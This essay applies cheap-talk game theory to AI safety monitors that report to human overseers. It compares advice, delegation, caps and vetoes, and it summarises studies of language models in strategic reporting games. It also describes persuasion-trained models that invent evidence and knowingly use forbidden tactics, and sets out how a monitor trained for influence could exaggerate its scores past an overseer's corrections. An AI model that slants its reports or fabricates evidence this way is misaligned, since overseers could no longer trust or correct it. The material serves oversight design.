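These limits are looser if exaggeration is penalized. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty that grows with the size of the misreport, as it would if someone audited a sample of reports. In the model's equilibria, the specialist nearly always claims a higher state than the true one, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claims. The receiver can infer low states exactly, but the highest states share the same few top reports because the specialist can't report anything above the top of the scale. A higher penalty reduces exaggeration and leaves fewer states sharing those reports. Checking a monitor's past scores could therefore let it report credibly on a finer scale than the table allows.

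### Language models in the same game

*Truthful AI Advisors*, the 2026 benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, compares language models with these predictions. Its eight models sent 39,569 messages at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The researchers used the same 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. They scored each message by how much it reduced uncertainty about which of 20 equal bins the state was in. Full disclosure scores 1 and an uninformative message scores 0.

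| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. The messages carried less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still far more than the equilibrium level. At a bias of 0.12, they carried about 4.5 times as much as the theory allows.

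The models' reports were very close to the true state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. With no bias, the models reported the state exactly.

An overseer can subtract a constant offset like this one, whether it is known or estimated from old cases. The benchmark's simulated reader estimated the offset by using pairs of messages and states to learn what each message implied. It recovered the state almost perfectly, so the models that exaggerated had a loss close to b², the same as if they had reported honestly.

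An engineer who took the reports at face value would do worse than one who corrected for the bias, but still better than the theory predicts for a fully rational engineer with a strategic monitor. Accepting θ + b every time gives a loss of b², which is 0.014 at a bias of 0.12. The equilibrium loss at that bias is 0.035.

### Ability and inclination

Some models reveal so much even though they seem able to work out a strategic message. When the prompt gave the number of intervals as a hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did, so they may reveal so much because they can't work out a strategic message.

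A model can state the right interval without deriving it, because the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. A second test therefore gave the models a false hint that there were two more intervals than the bias permits. Despite the hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, and instead sent labels such as "Interval 9" that fitted the false number. Gemini seems to have worked out the answer at least some of the time, while GPT-5.5 may have been applying a formula to whatever number it received.

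Some models can therefore be strategic but aren't unless prompted. The benchmark can't show that they lack the inclination, because vagueness would not have helped them. The benchmark's reader had learned how each model's messages related to the state. Against such a reader, a fully revealing model at a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014, while one that plays the equilibrium loses 0.050. The hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Their openness could come from honesty training, habit or a correct calculation that vagueness was pointless. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would next run an experiment in which vagueness helps the model.

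The hint results nearly came out backwards because of a decoding error. The researchers' preregistered decoder took the first number in each message and converted it into an estimate of the state with one linear formula. This worked well for the ordinary prompts, where nearly every message was a bare number. With the hint, some messages read "Interval 7" and others "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]", and the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave exact boundaries from the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the decoder scored it as using two intervals, with an information score of 0.17.

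The researchers corrected this by decoding each format separately, for example by treating a stated interval as its midpoint. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.54, close to the predicted 0.53. They also compared the text of each message directly with the equilibrium intervals, which requires no fitted formula. The percentages for the two hints come from that comparison. If an overseer uses software to turn monitors' messages into scores, a monitor may look vague only because the software misreads it, so somebody should read a sample of the raw messages.

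### Senders that learn from feedback

The models in the benchmark sent their messages without seeing how the receiver responded. Reinforcement learning adds that feedback, and the results then depend on how fast the receiver adapts.

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two simple learning programs play the game against each other for up to ten million rounds. The sender kept a running estimate of how well each message worked in each state, and the receiver did the same for each decision after each message. Both experimented often at first and less over time. They ended up in equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, the amount of information matched either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. The programs learned to be about as vague as the theory predicts, even though they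 had no training on human language and no concept of honesty.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a model in which only the sender learns. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and gives the best response to it. The paper proves that, under these conditions, learning never settles on any equilibrium once the bias exceeds a small threshold, which is 0.025 for the 21 states in its simulations.

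In the simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the meanings of the sender's messages kept rotating. The highest states shared a message. In each state below them, the sender learned to use the message for a slightly higher state, and the receiver adjusted to the new meaning. Eventually, the sender sent the message once used for the lowest state only when experimenting at random, so the receiver took it to mean "somewhere in the middle". The sender then began using it for middle states, and the cycle continued. At any given moment, though, the messages for the lower states were nearly all distinct, so a receiver who kept up could read them, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

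A monitor in continual training might behave like this sender, but few overseers could keep up with it as this receiver does. An engineer who calibrates a monitor once a quarter would interpret its new messages by what they meant at the last calibration. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who lags behind the sender would get less information, and that communication might even collapse. They have not tested this, and both papers use small tables of estimated payoffs rather than language models.

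### People also reveal more than the theory predicts

Experiments had found people to be unexpectedly open long before anyone tested language models. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders' messages carried more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, and that receivers relied on those messages more than was justified. Average payoffs were still close to the equilibrium prediction. *Cheap Talk Games*, a later replication in Taiwan, found the same excess, but play came closer to the theory when the game had three states instead of five, which suggests that some of the openness comes from the difficulty of the game.

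One explanation is that people dislike lying. Another is that they think only a step or two ahead. In the contest over adding and subtracting 0.1, a sender who stops after one or two rounds leaves information about the truth in the message that equilibrium reasoning would remove.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. A sender saw whether a color was blue or green and sent a message to a receiver, who chose one of three actions. Given the payoffs, the receiver in equilibrium would ignore the message and always take the same safe action. Two people shared each role and exchanged advice on how to play, which revealed their beliefs about the other side. The messages were again more informative than predicted. In the vast majority of cases, truthful senders were doing what was best for themselves given their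 beliefs about the receiver, but those beliefs seldom matched the ones required for equilibrium. People's truthfulness in a separate reporting task, with no receiver, did little to predict their truthfulness in the game.

If monitors resemble people in this respect, an honesty test in which nobody acts on the answer may poorly predict how a monitor reports when its message affects a decision. But the resemblance is uncertain, because people's messages in these experiments were noisy and varied from person to person, while the language models added their bias almost exactly.

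Openness among people can also fade with experience. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) found that senders exaggerated more over time and communication broke down. Receivers in the study heard from two competing senders whose preferences they didn't know, which is harder than hearing from one monitor with a known bias.

### Training that rewards influence

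A developer might train a monitor on whether its reports match states that later become known. This rewards accuracy and gives the monitor no reason to slant them. A developer might instead train it on whether the overseer follows its advice, which rewards influence. This could happen by accident if, for example, a company counted accepted recommendations as successes.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models only to persuade. The models played prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and tried to convince another model, acting as juror, to convict. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could detect invented claims. The reward was essentially how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose over three rounds.

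Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. When a juror started at a probability of 0.1, the smaller model raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after, and the larger model raised it by 0.37 before and 0.86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when playing a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

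Some of the invented claims were lies that the model could recognize as false, but others were errors. Wei and colleagues gave the models invented claims alongside the evidence and asked whether each claim was true. Models that had trained longer accepted more of the same false claims. Rewarding influence can therefore make a monitor worse at judging what is true, as well as less honest in reporting it. Asking such a monitor to double-check its claims would help an overseer less than it would have before the training.

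*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three competitive tasks, where performance improved slightly and deception increased sharply. In both studies, the models could use arguments and invented facts, which allow far more varied messages than a number between 0 and 1. The prosecutor also sought a conviction whatever the facts, which is a more extreme conflict than a bias toward 0.1 more masking. Neither result shows that a mildly biased monitor would invent evidence.

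The juror's role matters at least as much. Wei and colleagues trained only the prosecutor, so the juror never learned to discount its claims. The receiver that Calvano and colleagues studied discounts everything immediately, and most of the information survived even though the sender was rewarded for influence. Real overseers fall between these two cases because they learn to distrust a monitor that exaggerates, but slowly.

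The models currently add a constant offset, which the overseer can subtract, but this pattern would probably not last if they were trained for influence. Suppose an engineer measures the privacy monitor's offset after each round of training and subtracts it from then on. In the next round, the monitor gets the decision its bias favors by adding 0.1 more than the engineer subtracts. By the fifth round it adds 0.5, and since the scale ends at 1, every log above 0.5 gets the top score. The engineer can still read the scores of the less sensitive logs but can no longer tell the sensitive ones apart. Scores bunch at the top in the same way in Kartik's equilibria and in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. If the monitor scores dangerous actions, the overseer most needs detail at the top of the scale.

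Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. Instructions listing the forbidden tactics helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued, and the models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in their written reasoning before using it. Teaching the models to recognize invented claims made them almost perfectly accurate at that task, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden tactic worked better, reducing the number per case by more than half. But persuasiveness then increased by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters or more without the penalty, and distortions of the facts were harder to remove than pressure on the juror. The penalty also depended on another model to spot the forbidden tactics, which was feasible because every case came with a complete list of the evidence. There is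 no such list when a monitor reports on ten million log lines, so it would be safer to reward the monitor for accuracy on cases with known answers and to keep the overseer's decisions out of its reward.

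## Giving one specialist the decision

The engineer could let the privacy monitor set the masking level instead of asking it for advice. The monitor would then have no reason to be vague, because nobody would correct its choice. Every log would get 0.1 too much masking, but in this model the engineer would usually still be better off than with vague advice.

### Delegation compared with advice

Full delegation costs the engineer b², which is less than the loss from advice not only at a bias of 0.1 but at every bias where advice can carry any information. Arve and Honryo (2025), in *Delegation in Teams*, give the loss from advice with N intervals as

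1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The second term is b² with two intervals and larger with more, and the first term is always positive. So if the monitor's reports distinguish at least two intervals, the overseer's loss is larger with advice than with delegation. Dessein (2002) showed more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that an overseer should delegate to a better-informed specialist rather than ask it for advice, unless their conflict is large relative to the overseer's uncertainty.

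Once the monitor's bias b reaches 1/4, the engineer can no longer learn anything from its reports. Letting the monitor decide is still better than deciding without information until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29.

Delegation's advantage over advice is proportionally greatest when the two sides nearly agree. The loss from advice is roughly b/3, where b is the bias, so halving the bias halves that loss but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter. At a bias of 0.01, the loss from advice is about 33 times the loss from delegation.

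All this assumes that the engineer gives up the decision. When the monitor masks 0.6, the engineer can infer that θ is 0.5 and will want to lower the masking. If the monitor expects that, it will exaggerate, and it is again only advising the engineer. Software permissions may bind an engineer more firmly than a manager's promise, but whoever set the permissions can usually change them.

The informational argument also assumes a strategic monitor, meaning one that has learned to exaggerate. If the monitor instead reports the state plus a known bias, as language models mostly did in tests by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the engineer can subtract the bias, and the reason to delegate is to save time.

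The engineer could also delegate to someone whose bias lies between the engineer's and the monitor's, which Dessein found to be best in some cases. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.28, so delegating to it gives a loss of 0.078. A colleague with a bias of 0.14 could instead decide after hearing the monitor's advice. The loss would then be 0.060, with 0.020 from the colleague's bias and 0.040 from the vagueness of the monitor's advice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers an intermediary who leans the opposite way from the specialist and only passes on advice. It finds that this filtered advice beats delegation for some degrees of conflict.

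### Limits on what the monitor may decide

The engineer can improve on full delegation by ruling out some decisions in advance. The economist Bengt Holmström, whose work includes *On The Theory of Delegation*, introduced the problem of choosing which decisions to permit in 1977. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), he proved that in the uniform model with squared losses and a constant bias, the best set of permitted decisions is an interval. If the monitor leans toward more masking, the engineer only needs to set an upper limit.

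The right limit follows from a simple condition. A cap affects only the logs for which the monitor would like to exceed it, so it should equal the engineer's best decision for those logs. With a cap at c, they are the logs with θ above c − b. Their average sensitivity is (c − b + 1)/2, and setting this equal to c gives

c = 1 − b.

At b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9. For any log below 0.8, the monitor masks θ + 0.1 as before. For the rest it masks 0.9, which is too much for some and too little for others but right on average. The engineer's loss is b² on the first group, which makes up a share 1 − 2b of all logs. On the second group, the gap runs evenly from b down to −b, which adds 2b³/3. The total is

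(1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Loss from best advice | Loss from full delegation | Loss with a cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The cap makes little difference at small biases and a lot at large ones. It also extends the range in which delegation is worthwhile, from 0.29 to 0.5. At 0.5 the cap has come down to 1/2, the level the engineer would choose blind. (Half of the gain comes free in practice, since nobody can mask more than everything. A limit at 1 already lowers the loss to b² − 2b³/3.)

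For a real monitor, the cap limits what it may do alone, and should apply to the kind of decision the monitor is biased toward. A monitor that tends to approve too much needs a list of actions it may never approve, like the one in Anthropic's auto mode, but can be free to block any action. In the model, escalation helps only if the person who receives the logs investigates them. Suppose the monitor passes every log above 0.8 to the engineer. If the engineer doesn't open them, the engineer's best response is to mask 0.9, which is the same result the cap would have produced.

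### Keeping a veto

Many overseers would rather keep a veto than give up the decision entirely. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the overseer worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The closed rule in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model shows why.

Suppose the existing policy masks 0.5 of the data, and the engineer must either accept the monitor's proposal or keep that policy. With b = 0.1, the equilibrium is as follows.

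| Sensitivity θ | The monitor's proposal | Masking that results |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | θ + 0.1 | θ + 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | One that the engineer rejects | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.8 | θ + 0.1 | θ + 0.1 |

When the existing policy is far from right, the engineer accepts a proposal that is 0.1 too high because keeping the policy would be worse. When the policy is nearly right, the engineer has less to gain from a change and more reason to suspect that the monitor is exaggerating. The engineer would reject a modest increase, so the monitor either leaves the policy at 0.5 or proposes 0.9. The engineer accepts 0.9 because, for logs between 0.6 and 0.8, it is on average no worse than 0.5.

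With the veto, the engineer's loss is b² + 16b³/3, or 0.015 at a bias of 0.1. This is half the loss from advice, but 50% more than the loss from full delegation, because the veto makes decisions less precise without reducing the average shift of 0.1.

### Rewarding a specialist for finding out

So far the monitor has known θ from the start, but Gilligan and Krehbiel's committee must first do work to learn it, and this work adds k to the committee's loss. The floor can see whether the committee has done the work but not what it found. The committee does the work only if knowing θ would reduce its loss by more than k.

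The same comparison applies to the monitor under each arrangement, again at b = 0.1.

| Arrangement | Engineer's loss if the monitor is informed | Highest cost the monitor would bear to become informed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice (open rule) | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Closed rule, existing policy at 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.088 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| Delegation capped at 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.081 |

If investigating costs 0.07, a monitor that only advises (the open rule) will not do it, and the engineer's loss is 0.083 rather than 0.031. Under any of the other arrangements, the monitor investigates. Its failure to investigate under the open rule is wasteful for the two together, because the information would be worth 0.053 to each, or 0.106 in total. But the monitor bears the whole cost and disregards the engineer's share of the benefit.

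The floor prefers the closed rule to the open rule for any bias below about 0.16 under Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas, however hard it is for the committee to gain expertise. When the bias is somewhat larger, the floor prefers the closed rule only if the committee would otherwise stay ignorant, and when it is larger still, the floor prefers the open rule. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* concludes that if the committee's members lean the same way, the gains from the closed rule outweigh its distributional losses even when the bias is large.

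The overseer can also make expertise easier to acquire or pick a less biased specialist. Gilligan and Krehbiel describe a case in which the House of Representatives did both and also gave a committee more control over the decision. After several sessions in the 1970s ended without a national energy law, the House set up a special energy committee, gave it extra staff, filled it with more moderate members than many of the committees it drew on, and allowed only amendments that the committee itself offered. The law passed, but one case can't show which of the changes mattered.

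### What expertise costs a monitor

Gilligan and Krehbiel write that a congressional committee becomes expert by calling witnesses, issuing subpoenas, holding hearings and assigning staff. A monitor could do the equivalent by opening more of the log files, tracing where the copied data would go, running a suspicious script in a sandbox, or reasoning for longer before answering.

A committee investigates on its own members' time, while the company pays for a monitor's computing time. The argument for rewarding expertise therefore applies to a monitor only if something discourages it from investigating, as training could by penalizing long answers, slow responses or extra tool calls. Without such a penalty, an overseer who wants a more thorough check can order one and read the record of tool calls to see whether it happened. The argument may apply better to the team that builds the monitor,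 because a security team has little reason to spend months on a tool if engineers routinely override its results.

The best limits change if investigating takes the monitor effort. Ball and Gao study a specialist that chooses how hard to investigate and may find nothing. When its bias is small, the best rule combines a cap with a gap, a range of forbidden decisions around the one it would choose if it knew nothing. For the privacy monitor, that decision is 0.6. If the engineer forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.7, an uninformed monitor has to pick one of those two values, each 0.1 away from what it wants. Adding this gap to full delegation raises the most effort the monitor would spend to become informed from 0.083 to about 0.093. When the monitor is informed, the engineer loses less than 0.001 because the gap rules out some well-founded decisions near 0.6.

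This sort of pressure does less harm when the monitor is biased. An unbiased monitor with no information would choose 0.5, as the engineer would, so forbidding 0.5 leaves both with a worse choice whenever the search fails. With a biased monitor, the engineer can forbid 0.6 and leave 0.5 available. Ball and Gao prove that, for some amounts of effort an investigation might require, the overseer does better with a slightly biased specialist than with an unbiased one.

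Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, reach a similar conclusion about specialists who share the overseer's goals but start with different beliefs. In their simplest example, one of two policies is right, and choosing it is worth 1. A specialist who is already 80% sure gains at most 0.2 from checking, while one who thinks the odds are even gains up to 0.5. If the effort of checking subtracts 0.3 from the payoff, only the second specialist will check. In the full model, the specialist also chooses what kind of evidence to collect, and differences between the specialist's starting beliefs and the overseer's distort the final decision. The best specialist is then somewhat less certain than the overseer but leans the same way. The result is the same whether the specialist decides or only recommends.

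This could matter for monitors that see mostly harmless traffic. A reviewer that expects 99% of requests to be safe, roughly the Codex reviewer's approval rate, gains at most 0.01 by examining a request closely. Training the monitor on data with more attacks might give a developer more careful checks, but also more false alarms.

When the specialist can choose what to learn, advice may be better than delegation. A specialist that will make the decision itself learns what it needs to find its own favorite option. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* identifies cases in which a specialist that has to persuade someone else gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and in those cases advice is better.

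### Monitors that approve or block

Many monitors approve or block an action rather than choose a level. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, show that delegation loses its advantage over advice for such yes-or-no decisions. If the specialist's bias is small, both lead to the same decisions.

Suppose half of an AI agent's requests are harmful. To the engineer, approving a safe request is worth 1, approving a harmful one is worth −2, and blocking either is worth 0. With no other information, the engineer would block everything. The monitor's evidence about each request amounts to a score from 0 to 1, and safe requests tend to score higher. For any cutoff t, a share 1 − t² of safe requests and (1 − t)² of harmful ones score above t. An engineer who could see the scores would approve requests that score above 2/3.

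The monitor gets an extra benefit b from each safe approval, perhaps because its training rewarded finished tasks. It therefore prefers to approve when the probability of safety is above 2/(3 + b). Because b is an amount of payoff, it isn't comparable to the 0.1 of extra masking.

| Monitor's extra benefit b | Its cutoff | Safe requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Engineer's average gain per request |
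|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 56% | 11% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 89% | 44% | 0 |

At b = 1, the engineer knows that some of the approved requests scored between 0.50 and 0.67 and should have been blocked. But the monitor's recommendation doesn't show which ones, and approving all the requests it recommends for approval is better than blocking them all. The engineer therefore follows the recommendation, and the monitor has no reason to distort it. In the masking problem, the engineer could respond to a suspected exaggeration by masking slightly less, but here the engineer can only approve or block. Once b exceeds 3, the engineer ignores the monitor and blocks everything, which is better than delegating.

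The result changes if the engineer has independent evidence about the request. Garfagnini and colleagues consider an engineer who decides the clear cases alone and hands the doubtful ones to the monitor. This works exactly as well as asking the monitor to recommend approving or blocking. But if the monitor can use three or more grades, asking for advice works better than delegating, because the engineer can weigh each grade against the other evidence. An engineer with such evidence should therefore ask the monitor for a graded report and keep the decision.

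The paper also examines a rule under which an action goes ahead only if both sides independently approve it. The engineer does worse under this rule than with advice, even though requiring two approvals sounds safest. The monitor's approval matters only when the engineer also approves, so the monitor has less reason to be careful. In companies that require two approvals for risky actions, each reviewer will probably rely somewhat on the other.

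### Delegating after an automated score

In some systems an algorithm scores every case, and the overseer then decides whether to act on the score or pass the case to a specialist. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handles reports of child maltreatment this way. Reports with a high enough risk score go forward automatically, and a social worker decides on the others.

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, asks when an overseer should let a specialist decide a case. In the model, the specialist has one piece of evidence that the overseer lacks, and it may point either way. Delegation helps only if the specialist's decision would depend on which way the evidence points, and the overseer would make the same decision in each case after seeing that evidence.

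For example, suppose the engineer wants to block any action with more than a 30% chance of being harmful, while a human expert would block only above 50%. The automated score puts an action at 40%. If the expert's check will move the estimate to either 20% or 70%, the engineer should delegate, since both would approve at 20% and block at 70%. If the check can only move it to 20% or 45%, the expert will approve either way, even though the engineer would block at 45%. The engineer should then block the action without asking, because 40% is already above the engineer's 30% limit.

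An expert who knows more can therefore be worse to delegate to. Suppose the risk score is 60%. An expert with nothing to add would block the action, as the engineer would. An expert whose check moves the score to either 40% or 80% will approve the action half of the time, against the engineer's wishes. Delegation is worthwhile only if the check is much stronger, such as one that could lower the score to 10%.

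For this reason, Xu finds that a rule requiring a human to decide every case can make decisions worse than the algorithm alone. The finding depends on the human having a different bias from the overseer, so it is not an argument against human review in general. It suggests sending people the cases where their evidence could change the overseer's mind.

### Choosing among several specialists

When several specialists each know part of the answer, whoever decides must get information from the others. Arve and Honryo model a decision that should equal the sum of several independent facts, each known to one specialist. All the specialists report to the overseer if the overseer keeps the decision, but if one specialist decides, the others report to that specialist. How vague their reports are then depends on how far their biases are from the decider's.

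The specialist whose preferences are closest to the overseer's isn't always the best choice. For example, three monitors might have biases of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and each might know a fact whose value is uniformly distributed over a range of length 1.

| Who decides | Loss from the decider's bias | Loss from vague reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 0 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Monitor with bias 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.062 |
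| Monitor with bias 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| Monitor with bias 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.114 |

The monitor with the middle bias is the best decider, because the most biased monitor reports more precisely to it than to the others. With only two specialists who hold equally important facts, neither has this advantage, because the difference between their biases is the same whichever one decides. The less biased one is then the better choice.

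If all the specialists share the same bias b, they tell each other everything, and delegating to any of them causes a loss of only b². An overseer who keeps the decision loses some of each specialist's information, so the case for delegation grows with the number of specialists. With three specialists, delegating is better than keeping the decision for biases up to 0.5, compared with 0.29 for one specialist. Monitors built from the same model might share a bias, though they would probably share errors too.

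Specialists who lean in opposite directions are harder to put in charge of each other. If the privacy and security monitors have biases of 0.1 and −0.1 and each holds a separate fact, the engineer loses 0.062 by keeping the decision and 0.071 by giving it to either one. The comparison doesn't change steadily with the bias. Arve and Honryo show that with opposite biases of equal size, the overseer should keep the decision at 1/24, delegate it at 1/12, and keep it again at 1/8. An overseer who knows the biases only roughly can't use a rule that fine. (The results are different when both specialists know the same fact, because the overseer can then compare their reports.)

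Arve and Honryo also consider an overseer who keeps the decision but has like-minded specialists report through a leader. This helps when the biases are so large that no specialist could say anything credible alone. A leader with two facts to report covers a wider range of possibilities, so the same bias matters less relative to that range. With four specialists, two with a bias of −1/4 and two with a bias of 1/4, reporting through two leaders is better than hearing each specialist separately, but separate reports are better if the biases are −1/6 and 1/6.

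### Misjudging the bias

All these rules require the overseer to know roughly how biased the specialist is. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested how well people judge an AI model's bias. In January 2025, they asked 300 people in the United States to make nine choices about gambling, waiting for money, sharing it and playing simple games. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction close to the average answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

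In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants also tended to expect the model to share their tastes; for example, those who gambled more expected it to gamble more. People who had used AI more often didn't predict its choices any better. In a second experiment, another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants. They projected their tastes about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate.

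The participants were online workers playing for small sums, and GPT-4o is now an old model. He et al. accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto the model is more likely to last, since people with different preferences can't all be right about the same model.

In their theoretical model, these mistakes lead people to delegate too much, and a better-aligned AI can leave them worse off. The same thing can happen to the engineer. Suppose the engineer has no other source of information and always believes that a monitor's bias is half its true size. A monitor with a bias of 0.6 seems to have a bias of 0.3, so the engineer expects a loss of 0.09 from delegating. Deciding without the monitor gives a smaller loss of 0.083, so the engineer does that. After the developer reduces the bias to 0.5, it seems to be 0.25, and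 the engineer expects delegating to give a loss of only 0.063. The engineer now delegates, and the actual loss is 0.25, three times as much as before.

Advice can also be better than delegation when the overseer doesn't know the specialist's bias. Garfagnini and colleagues cite this result from earlier work by Ottaviani, one of the coauthors.

A limit gives some protection even when the engineer is wrong about the bias. An engineer who mistook a bias of 0.5 for 0.25 would set the cap at 0.75, and the loss would be 0.109. That is still worse than deciding blind, but less than half the loss from delegating without a limit. At a smaller bias, the mistake hardly matters. If the true bias is 0.1 and the engineer believes it is 0.05, the cap is 0.95 instead of 0.9, and the loss rises only from 0.0087 to 0.0089.

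## Two specialists with opposing biases

The engineer in the logs example has two monitors, a privacy monitor with a bias of 0.1 and a security monitor with a bias of −0.1. Both observe θ and report at the same time. With only the privacy monitor's report, the engineer could learn at most whether θ was above or below 0.3. With both reports, the engineer can check whether they match, and monitors with opposite biases have little incentive to send the same false report.

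Mismatched reports are the hard case. If the privacy monitor reports 0.6 and the security monitor reports 0.5, one of them has shaded its report, and the engineer can't tell which. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 analysis, the engineer may learn nothing about the middle of the scale. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan started from essentially the same model in 2001, but in their analysis the engineer learns everything.

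### Ignoring reports that conflict

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium under the open rule, the engineer acts on the monitors' reports if they match. If they conflict, the engineer treats them as uninformative and masks 0.5, the best choice without any information. Either monitor can therefore get masking of 0.5 by contradicting the other.

| State θ | Privacy monitor wants | Security monitor wants | Who would rather have 0.5 than θ? |
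|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Neither |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Privacy monitor |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Privacy monitor |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Security monitor |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Neither |

At 0.35, honest reports would leave the privacy monitor 0.1 short of its target, while a disagreement would leave it only 0.05 away, so it disagrees. At 0.2, a disagreement would overshoot its target by 0.2, so the monitor does better to report the truth.

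In general, the privacy monitor prefers 0.5 when θ is less than 2b below it, and the security monitor prefers 0.5 when θ is less than 2b above it. With b = 0.1, this covers every state from 0.3 to 0.7. In that range, one of the monitors always prevents agreement, so the engineer learns only that θ lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Masking 0.5 is the right response because it is the midpoint. Outside the range, the engineer learns θ exactly.

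The unreported range is 4b wide, and the squared error within it averages (4b)²/12, so the engineer's loss is

4b × (4b)²/12 = 16b³/3.

With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.0053, about a sixth of the loss with one adviser. But the loss grows with the cube of the bias. At a bias of 0.2, the unreported range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the loss is 0.0427, eight times as large. At 0.25, the range covers the whole scale, so consulting the advisers doesn't help the engineer.

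The two monitors convey information only at the extremes, where both agree that masking 0.5 would be a serious mistake. In this respect they do better than a single biased monitor, because a monitor that leans toward more masking is least precise about the most sensitive logs.

### Answering a disagreement so that lies don't pay

Krishna and Morgan's *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* keeps the open rule and changes how the overseer responds to conflicting reports. For any bias up to 1/4, this produces an equilibrium in which both specialists always report the truth and the overseer's loss is zero.

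Take the reports of 0.6 from the privacy monitor and 0.5 from the security monitor. There are two possible lies to deter.

- If θ is really 0.5, the privacy monitor has exaggerated. It wants 0.6 and would have got 0.5 by being honest, so it gains from any masking between 0.5 and 0.7.
- If θ is really 0.6, the security monitor has understated. It wants 0.5 and would have got 0.6, so it gains from any masking between 0.4 and 0.6.

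The engineer doesn't have to work out which of these happened. If the engineer masks 0.4 or less, or 0.7 or more, neither monitor benefits from its lie. At 0.3, for example, exaggerating leaves the privacy monitor 0.3 from its target instead of 0.1, and understating leaves the security monitor 0.2 away instead of 0.1.

The same reasoning works for any pair of reports. If the privacy monitor reports p and the security monitor reports s, the engineer must avoid everything between s and s + 2b and everything between p − 2b and p. Each stretch is 2b long, so if 4b is no more than 1, the two can't cover the whole scale and a suitable response exists. When b is above 1/4, some pairs of reports leave no response that works as a punishment. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show more generally that full revelation is possible if the sizes of the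 two biases add up to no more than half the distance between the two states farthest apart.

A response must also be the engineer's best choice given the engineer's beliefs. To mask 0.3 after reading 0.6 and 0.5, the engineer has to believe that θ is about 0.3 on average. That belief is odd when two well-informed monitors have both reported at least 0.5. Equilibrium still allows it, because beliefs have to be correct only about things that happen in equilibrium, and in this one the monitors never disagree.

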